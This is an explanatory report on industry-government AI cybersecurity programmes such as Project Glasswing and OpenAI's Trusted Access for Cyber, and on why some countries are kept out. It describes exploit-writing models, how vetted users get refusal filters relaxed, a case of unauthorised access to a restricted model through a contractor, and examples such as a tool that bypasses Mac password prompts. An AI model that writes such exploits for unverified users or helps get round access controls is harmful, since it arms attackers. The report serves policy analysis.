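# International cooperation on AI-driven cybersecurity: what keeps countries out of industry-government programmes

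## What these programmes are and who takes part

In a vetted-access programme, an AI developer lets only approved organisations use a model that can find flaws in software and work out how to attack them. The aim is to let the people who maintain important systems repair them before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a programme called Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs another called Trusted Access for Cyber. Governments, cyber agencies and public testing bodies in several countries have since tried to join, and many had to wait, were admitted on limited terms or were refused. Both companies are American, so a foreign government that wants to take part depends on a private firm and on US law.

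### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that has coordinated the handling of such flaws for decades, defines it a little more widely as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to break in, often a short program or a specially built file. Many flaws never become exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and they thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A patch is the corrected code that the software's maintainer releases, and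 it protects only the machines on which somebody installs it.

A zero-day vulnerability is one that attackers can use before a fix exists, though usage varies. NIST's *zero day attack*, from the American standards body, defines the attack rather than the flaw. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, applies the term to any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. The thousands of zero-days that Anthropic said in April it had found were therefore flaws, not attacks.

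A flaw in wolfSSL, a free library that encrypts connections on billions of devices, shows how discovery leads to repair. The library checks certificates, the digital documents that confirm a website's identity. Mythos Preview found a gap in that check and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge a certificate, so that a fake bank site would look genuine to the visitor. According to Anthropic's record, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the company logged the flaw on 26 March 2026 and sent it privately to wolfSSL's maintainers, who acknowledged it the same day. They released a corrected version thirteen days later, on 8 April. A notice on a public security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) reproduced the maintainers' short description of the flaw and their thanks to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Anthropic withheld its full analysis for another 55 days, until 2 June, to give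 users time to update.

Security professionals call this procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC divides it into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. By convention, the finder keeps the flaw private for 90 days or, if a patch arrives sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter periods for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. These will normally become public after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, or earlier if a patch appears.

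Neither the finder of a flaw nor the maintainer controls deployment, when the fix is installed, and the earlier phases are already slow. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. This ratio is somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without an independent check and may include false alarms. In its May 2026 update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said the bottleneck was human capacity to check, report and patch flaws, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

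Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. WordPress, the website software, issued an emergency fix on 17 July 2026, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas.

Secrecy can also fail before the patch is out. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found bugs in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built working exploits and told the PHP Foundation privately. Everyone who knew was to stay silent until Thursday 22 October. Screenshots leaked on the 20th, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day, according to *What the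 PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fix. Mass hacking was largely, but narrowly, avoided.

### Why one model serves attackers and defenders

To repair a flaw, a defender has to find it, understand it and show that it is real, and the most convincing demonstration is a working exploit. An attacker does the same work except for the repair. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they did not train Mythos Preview specifically for attack. Its skill at attack came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which helped with both patching and exploiting.

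Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was given a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, and produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take control of a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by the next morning. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this ability to build whole attacks, more than the ability to spot flaws, was a main reason for the restricted release.

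A vetted-access programme checks the user as well as the request, because legitimate and criminal requests look alike. A request to probe a bank's login page reads the same whether the bank or a thief types it. This makes it hard to release the model to everyone with a filter that blocks attacks. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for such a release.

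Fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, raised the same fear when they appeared. They did help attackers find flaws, but they are now standard tools for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way in the long run, though they concede that attackers could gain first. Their argument rests on an analogy, and it comes from a company that sells a model. The head start that a programme gives may be short, which matters more for governments. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If that was about right, a country that joins half a year late has lost much of what the programme had to offer, and a long delay is nearly as bad for it as a refusal.

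### The bodies involved

Four kinds of body meet in these programmes, and they want different things.

The developer chooses who takes part. It wants to get important software repaired and keep its model away from criminals and hostile states, but it also wants to sell access to the model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing participants and others, after which it planned to charge $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

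An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. It wants to examine models early, preferably before release, to learn what they can do and how well their safeguards work. It is not responsible for running power stations or hospitals, or for repairing their software.

Britain set up the first of these institutes after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, building on a taskforce created that April, according to the OECD. The United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose mission statement describes the members as technical organisations. The emphasis then moved towards security. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and focused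 it on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech, though the minister maintained in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work would not change. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), kept the task of evaluating the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems. The head of South Korea's institute, Kim Myuhng-joo, described a general shift in focus towards malicious uses of AI in an interview with Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*. By December 2025 the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. When Mythos Preview arrived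 four months later, the institutes were already working on security, though as testers rather than defenders.

National cyber agencies defend networks and handle incidents. They include CISA in the United States, KISA in South Korea, ENISA in the European Union and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. After the WordPress attacks, CISA added the flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to be exploiting and gave federal bodies three days to deal with the more urgent one. These agencies want to learn of flaws before attackers do, and they may want to run the model on government systems themselves.

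The last group is sector regulators and infrastructure operators. A bank, hospital or water company wants to scan the systems it depends on. A bank supervisor is responsible for the stability of the sector, so it wants to know what the model has found at the firms it oversees. Under Glasswing's original rules, findings stayed inside the partner organisation. In May 2026 Anthropic let partners share them with regulators, industry bodies and other security teams, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

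It is not obvious which of these bodies should approach a developer on a country's behalf. The institute knows how to test models, the cyber agency knows the networks, and a finance ministry may have the most urgent reason to ask. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* presents the institute as the country's representative on AI safety and its link to foreign partners, but those partners are other institutes and international organisations, not the companies that own the models.

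### What "access" means

Defensive access is permission to use a model to find and fix flaws in systems one is responsible for. With this kind of access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Evaluation access is permission to test a model to measure its capabilities, safeguards and risks. UK AISI ran Mythos Preview through its two cyber ranges, which are simulations of multistep attacks, and reported that it was the first model to complete both. The British government learned from this how dangerous the model was, but the testing fixed no flaws in British hospitals' networks. A minister who announces that the country "has access" may mean only evaluation access.

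Announcements also mislead by counting organisations as participants before they have working access, that is, before they are using the model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, clearly had working access by May, when Anthropic reported that the firm had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, but each still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could begin.

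### What can stand in the way

The obstacles fall into three groups:

- Legal: no agreement or licence covers the use, for instance because a government has not signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement to cooperate that is normally not legally binding.
- Security: the developer or its government doubts that the applicant can keep the model, or the list of unrepaired flaws it produces, out of the wrong hands.
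- Resourcing: the applicant or the developer lacks the money, computing power or skilled staff to put the model to use.

In real cases, these obstacles overlap. For example, a government can require a licence, which is a legal obstacle, because it is worried about security. The practical test is whether work could have started with a signature, a safer set-up, or more people and money.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

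- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing with eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations.
- May: Anthropic allows partners to share findings outside the programme.
- 22 May: Anthropic reports that it and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws.
- 2 June: Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department requires a licence before foreign nationals can use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5.
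- 17 July: Attackers exploit a WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after the patch.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals and moves Glasswing members into one of them.
- 21 October: PHP's maintainers release emergency fixes a day early, after a leak.
- 2 November: Anthropic's count stands at 5,087 flaws reported and 629 patched.
- 31 December: Last day on which flaws that Anthropic reports fall under its 90-day deadline.

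## Project Glasswing: how Anthropic chooses partners and on what terms

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself, and every one it named at the launch on 7 April was American. Besides itself, Anthropic listed eleven organisations: nine technology firms (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not name them. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, which gave them a head start over any foreign agency that first heard of it on launch day.

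At the price Anthropic planned to charge afterwards, the $100 million in usage credits would cover about four trillion tokens of code for the model to read. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to the Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, to help open-source maintainers cope with the coming changes. It therefore provided $25 in credits for every dollar it donated. This comparison is a little harsh because members can also spend credits on writing patches, but the shortage of people to make repairs soon became the programme's main difficulty. In August, the company added a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

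### Terms for members

Members may use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected this to include penetration testing (attacking a system to see whether its defences hold) and looking for weaknesses in programs without seeing their source code. "Defensive" describes whose systems a member works on and why, since the techniques are often the same ones attackers use.

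Anthropic did not specify its security requirements for new members when it expanded the programme in June, but in October it published detailed rules for the tier into which Glasswing members were to move. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation in that tier must attest that it has phishing-resistant logins, access keys that it replaces at least every seven days, managed devices with malware protection, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. A large American bank probably has all of this already, but a small ministry or a regional hospital group may lack the money and staff to put it in place.

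The rules on sharing findings matter most to those outside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), the partners had pushed for the original ban on sharing because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about publicity for their involvement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement (The Star, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). The confidentiality terms were part of the agreements that partners signed.

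When Anthropic relaxed the ban in May, it also let partners reveal their membership and share tools and code, provided that they followed responsible disclosure. They may now share even with the public and the media, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Because partners share at their own discretion, a bank supervisor in a country without access has no right to be told that its banks run a flawed product, although a partner may now tell it.

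### The June expansion and the 100-million test

Anthropic's expansion of 2 June included utilities, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members are vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations, including governments, rely on. Anthropic looked for partners for which a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

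The figure applies to most partners but not all, so it is a guide rather than a strict threshold. It still favours companies whose software is used worldwide over, for example, a water company in a country of ten million people, which would fall short however badly an attack would harm those people. New Zealand, which press reports place among the member countries, has only about five million inhabitants, so a member there must have many users abroad or have been admitted on other grounds.

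Anthropic has not published a full list of members, though it has named a few more in passing, such as Cloudflare in May and the consultancy Booz Allen in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Most of what is known about the others comes from journalists. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the Pentagon among the early members, and Digital Today, a Korean outlet, counted the US government among the first 50 partners without saying which agencies. NATO and the EU's cyber agency ENISA got access in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The list of countries also comes from the Financial Times, which got it from one unnamed person. TechCrunch repeated the list, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical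 Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces TechCrunch's version.

| Member | Type | Who named it |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven launch partners | Nine technology firms, a bank and a non-profit, all American | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare | American internet company | Anthropic |
| Booz Allen | American consultancy | Anthropic |
| The Pentagon | US defence department | Press: Tech Brew, from the Wall Street Journal |
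| NATO and ENISA | Military alliance; EU cyber agency | Press: SiliconANGLE, from the Financial Times |
| Unnamed organisations in seven EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden) and in Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand | Not stated | Press: Glenbrook, from TechCrunch and the Financial Times |

The fourteen countries fit Anthropic's count of more than 15, but they are only examples, so a country's absence from the list proves little. TechCrunch described them as friendly to the United States, and neither China nor Russia is among them. For India, Canada and Australia, the list shows at most that some organisation there had an offer, not that a government body was involved or that anyone had started work. Press accounts are also imprecise about the type of member. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's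 kingmakers* (2026) put the total at more than 200 "companies and governments", whereas Anthropic spoke only of organisations.

### Why Anthropic limits access

Anthropic's basic reason for limiting access to Mythos is the lack of safeguards that are both strong and precise. It warned in May that if another developer released an equally capable model without such safeguards, almost anyone in the world could exploit flawed software cheaply. In April, Anthropic planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and later release Mythos-class models to everyone.

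As a compromise, Anthropic now sells the same underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations. When the first Fable model appeared in June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters might catch some legitimate security work. By October the filters on the public models were blocking most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

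Anthropic therefore settled for filters that block nearly all security work without needing to distinguish defenders from attackers. As a result, honest defenders without approval are refused help when they test their own systems. A government that joins the programme now gets those filters relaxed.

The other danger is that unauthorised people gain access to the model itself, and this seems to have happened within weeks. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Its members talk on a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group also guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from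 Mercor, an AI-training start-up. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access to the model through a vendor's systems and said it had no evidence that the problem extended beyond them. It did not confirm the details, which come from Bloomberg's reporting, though a live demonstration is fairly good evidence. The episode weakens the argument for keeping membership small because each new member adds a place from which the model could leak. This leak came through Anthropic's own supplier, so refusing a foreign cyber agency would not have stopped it.

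### Flaws found and the shortage of people to fix them

By late May, most of the first partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One partner bank used the model to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

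Partners chose to report these results. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better evidence because outsiders checked part of it. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (about 91%) were real and that 1,094 (62%) deserved a high or critical rating. The model often rated real flaws too severely, so a person still has to check each finding before anyone can decide what to fix first.

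Far fewer flaws were patched. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had patches. It gave three reasons: many reports were still within the normal 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who write patches had more work than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The first reason should have mattered less over time, but in November still only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch. Part of the backlog was always recent because new reports kept arriving, but the low share suggests that overwork was a large part of the problem.

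Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product called Claude Security, its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos. Anthropic's explanation is that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who must first receive and check a report. A country that gets access to Mythos but has few engineers to act on the findings may therefore benefit less than one whose engineers use a public model. Even countries with many engineers may struggle. A joint report by three security advisory bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term, according to CyberScoop.

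Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, criticised the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected above all to having to take the company's word. Anthropic argues that publishing details before a patch is in place would endanger users. For many flaws it instead published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later that it had the details on a given date. The danger to users is a good reason to withhold the details, but a poor reason for the May update to omit how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws had been fixed.

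Later figures are larger but no easier to check. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found 5,500 more by October. Reviewers had rated over 33,000 flaws as high or critical severity. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of members, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. That estimate is doubtful because members with good results may have been more likely to respond.

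Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It then started a programme that sends engineers as well as models to critical infrastructure operators, and launched a free scanning service for open-source projects.

### A company as gatekeeper

Anthropic decided which organisations could first use Mythos Preview to look for their own flaws, and therefore indirectly which countries got early protection. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to the model. Lobbying favours those who already have contacts in San Francisco or Washington. Voters in Canada and India had no say in the choice, and governments that Anthropic passed over had nowhere to appeal.

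Anthropic's reply has to be pieced together from its announcements. It chooses partners by how widely their code is used, so the benefit is meant to spread well beyond the members. For example, when Mythos Preview found a way to take complete control of a Linux machine, the fix was available to every country that uses Linux. In June, Anthropic said that it intended to extend its geographical reach much further, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In April, it had suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the best place for such work in the medium term.

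The argument from shared code holds for operating systems, browsers and cloud services, which most countries buy from the same few suppliers. It does not hold for a tax office's own software or a control system that an engineering firm built for one national grid, because nobody outside the country has much reason to scan those. There was also a case for deciding quickly and privately, since Anthropic expected its lead to be short and governments could easily have taken that long to set up an independent body. But this excuses only the choices made in April. By October Anthropic had shared part of the decision, but only with the United States government.

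### From invitation to application: the Cyber Verification Program

For six months Anthropic ran Glasswing alongside the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security professionals looser filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two and let any security team apply for Mythos 5.1, then the newest version. Before the merger, Mythos 5.1 had been open only to some verified organisations in the United States, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and, since November, Mythos 5.2.

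| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, longer at present |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

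At every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It considers Defense Access enough for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the top tier. Glasswing's members moved into the top tier as a group. A newcomer has to show that it is authorised to test critical infrastructure systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

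This is an improvement for foreign applicants, who no longer have to wait for Anthropic to pick them. The rules don't restrict applicants by nationality, and Anthropic clearly expects applications from abroad, since the credentials it accepts from testing firms include CHECK, a British government scheme. Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to test them, have a separate category. They must name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and supply evidence of skill, such as certificates or a redacted report.

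Some of the terms still suit a company better than a state. Ordinary approval covers work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure, and work for customers needs separate permission. A national cyber agency that wants to scan the country's hospitals would seem to need that separate permission. Anthropic also keeps participants' data by default to watch for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. A foreign agency without an exemption would be giving an American company a record of the weaknesses in the agency's systems. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

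Specialized Access raises a more political problem. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, which is why it sets no target review time. A foreign team that wants to test its own country's interbank payment system at this level must therefore first be reviewed by the US government as well as Anthropic. This may be no trouble for a close ally, but applicants cannot avoid the review through money or technical skill.

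Approval also does not give immediate access. On most products an administrator has to enable the programme for particular users, and on outside cloud platforms Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service generally could not join at first unless they had an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock did not support the human review that Anthropic requires. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector teams through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that can handle work under US arms-export rules.

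Cost had become less of an obstacle by then. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic delayed the general release it had promised in the spring. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. While the pause lasts, an organisation without approval can use Fable 5.2, with the cyber filters on, but no newer frontier model from Anthropic.

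## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: entry by verification

OpenAI took applications for Trusted Access for Cyber, while Anthropic spent the spring choosing members for Glasswing. OpenAI started the programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing opened. Individuals could get access by passing an automated identity check, but only teams in an invitation-only scheme could use the most permissive models. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) encouraged security researchers to ask about that scheme. In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It has since made the programme part of Daybreak, its range of security products, and the two main access levels are now Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

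### Two layers of refusal

OpenAI uses automated filters to screen security requests to its models, and it also trains the models themselves to refuse some requests. For most approved applicants, it relaxes the filters on its general model. It gives a smaller group a separate cyber model trained to refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI's 7 May announcement, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), includes two sample requests that show how the levels of access differ. The first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, so that a defender could test a fix. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and suggested safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to use the exploit to run a command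 on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and tested it on a local server.

At this stage the cyber model was more permissive than the general model but hardly more skilled, and OpenAI recommended the general model to most defenders. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on 22 June, was also more skilled. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5.

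The gap in permissiveness became very wide in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI assembled a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, and counted how many each model would carry out. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57%, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without any approval.

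Blue approval therefore makes almost no difference to a team that wants to imitate a serious attack. It helps with reading code, sorting through reported flaws and checking patches, which is what most defenders need. The test measured willingness rather than skill. In another OpenAI test, of finding and writing up flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the cyber model, apparently because the cyber model's reports were sometimes too short.

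### How an application works

Individuals, companies and governments apply through separate routes. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may then ask about the organisation, its security skills, its planned work and the account it will use, and may request evidence that the organisation can be trusted. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

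Applicants also have to protect their accounts, since anyone who took over an approved account would gain access to a model with fewer restrictions. From June, OpenAI required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, and let organisations attest that their own sign-on systems were phishing-resistant. In September it began requiring hardware security keys for all individual accounts in the programme.

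After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular staff or projects, and users have to switch it on for their requests. The access levels at the end of November were as follows.

| Level | Who can apply | General models with fewer refusals | Cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Older models up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | None |
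| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | All of those, plus newer ones up to GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with a further approval | Organisations that already have Red | As for Red | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI released its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. It trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a few approved customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful. OpenAI verifies each customer's security set-up before they can use the model.

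It is not entirely clear whether a government body can get access to Red. OpenAI describes the tier as open only to "approved business and enterprise organizations", which would exclude a ministry, but it also points governments to an application form for both tiers. The wording is probably meant to keep out individuals. OpenAI reviews applications itself, and its terms give the US government no formal part in the decision, whereas Anthropic's terms for its top tier do.

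In May OpenAI listed credential theft, hiding from detection, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems as off limits. In practice the limit depends more on permission than on technique. In August, as an example of what Red allows, the company showed GPT-5.6-Cyber accepting a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. A criminal could use the same tool to take over someone's logged-in accounts. The request is acceptable because the user has permission to test the machine, but OpenAI has to establish that mostly from what the user declares.

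### The EU Cyber Action Plan

OpenAI offered the programme to the EU in May, when the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to Mythos. On 11 May George Osborne, a former British finance minister, wrote to the Commission and the member states about the offer, according to a report on the website of the American radio station KFGO. Osborne heads OpenAI for Countries, the company's initiative for working with governments, and called the offer the OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan. Croft (2026) reported in *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* that the company also approached ENISA. Osborne said the aim was for Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure to be properly defended, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

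At first, companies had more success than institutions in getting access. On 12 May OpenAI announced that it was granting access to Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish firms BBVA and Telefónica, the British security company Sophos, the German financial firm Scalable Capital and dozens of others (Sandle, 2026, *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*). The scheme covered finance, telecoms, energy and public services.

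Some European companies already had access to OpenAI's model, but the Commission had only an offer. Raconteur, a British business magazine, therefore overstated the position when it wrote that the EU already had access to "the next best thing" to Mythos. Its comparison of the models was better supported. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, so Europe was being offered a comparable tool.

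Raconteur also suggested that OpenAI wanted better relations with Brussels, which was considering whether to class ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under EU law. The offer may well have been both lobbying and help. Governments should consider the motive, even if a telecoms company with a working tool need not, because a company can withdraw an offer it made to win goodwill.

By 22 June OpenAI had set up Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions such as ENISA, which later tested GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) adds Poland. Korean firms and Japanese institutions thus also gained access through OpenAI. OpenAI separately described its relationship with Britain as a partnership on both testing and cyber defence.

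A partnership with a country may involve a ministry, a cyber agency or only a few companies, and does not by itself give them working access. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published at the end of July, described work to equip EU and national cyber agencies with the company's most advanced cyber models, but did not name the agencies or give the number using the models.

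### Broad or narrow access

OpenAI argues that a small list of partners leaves too many defenders without help. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposes replacing case-by-case judgement with objective tests, such as identity checks. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, quoted in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, the company criticised the view that strong cyber tools should go only to "a very small group of approved partners". OpenAI did not name Anthropic, whose programme then had about fifty members.

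There are good reasons for this approach. Repairs to widely shared code do not fix a town's own billing system or a badly configured hospital network. OpenAI also expected many suppliers to offer capable models soon, including models that anyone can download, in which case a long restriction would hold back defenders more than attackers. The programme also reached more organisations than Glasswing. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September, about ten times Glasswing's membership in June. This comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's lead, since one organisation can have several workspaces and many of the 2,000 presumably had only the lower tier.

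The case against broad access is that each new user could misuse the model or lose control of an account. A developer can get to know every security team in a programme with fifty members, but with thousands of users it has to rely on documents, automated checks and monitoring, so a mistake in verification matters more. An identity check shows who an applicant is, but not what they will do later or whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test. OpenAI admitted in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both from misuse and from the model misbehaving, but decided that helping defenders justified those risks.

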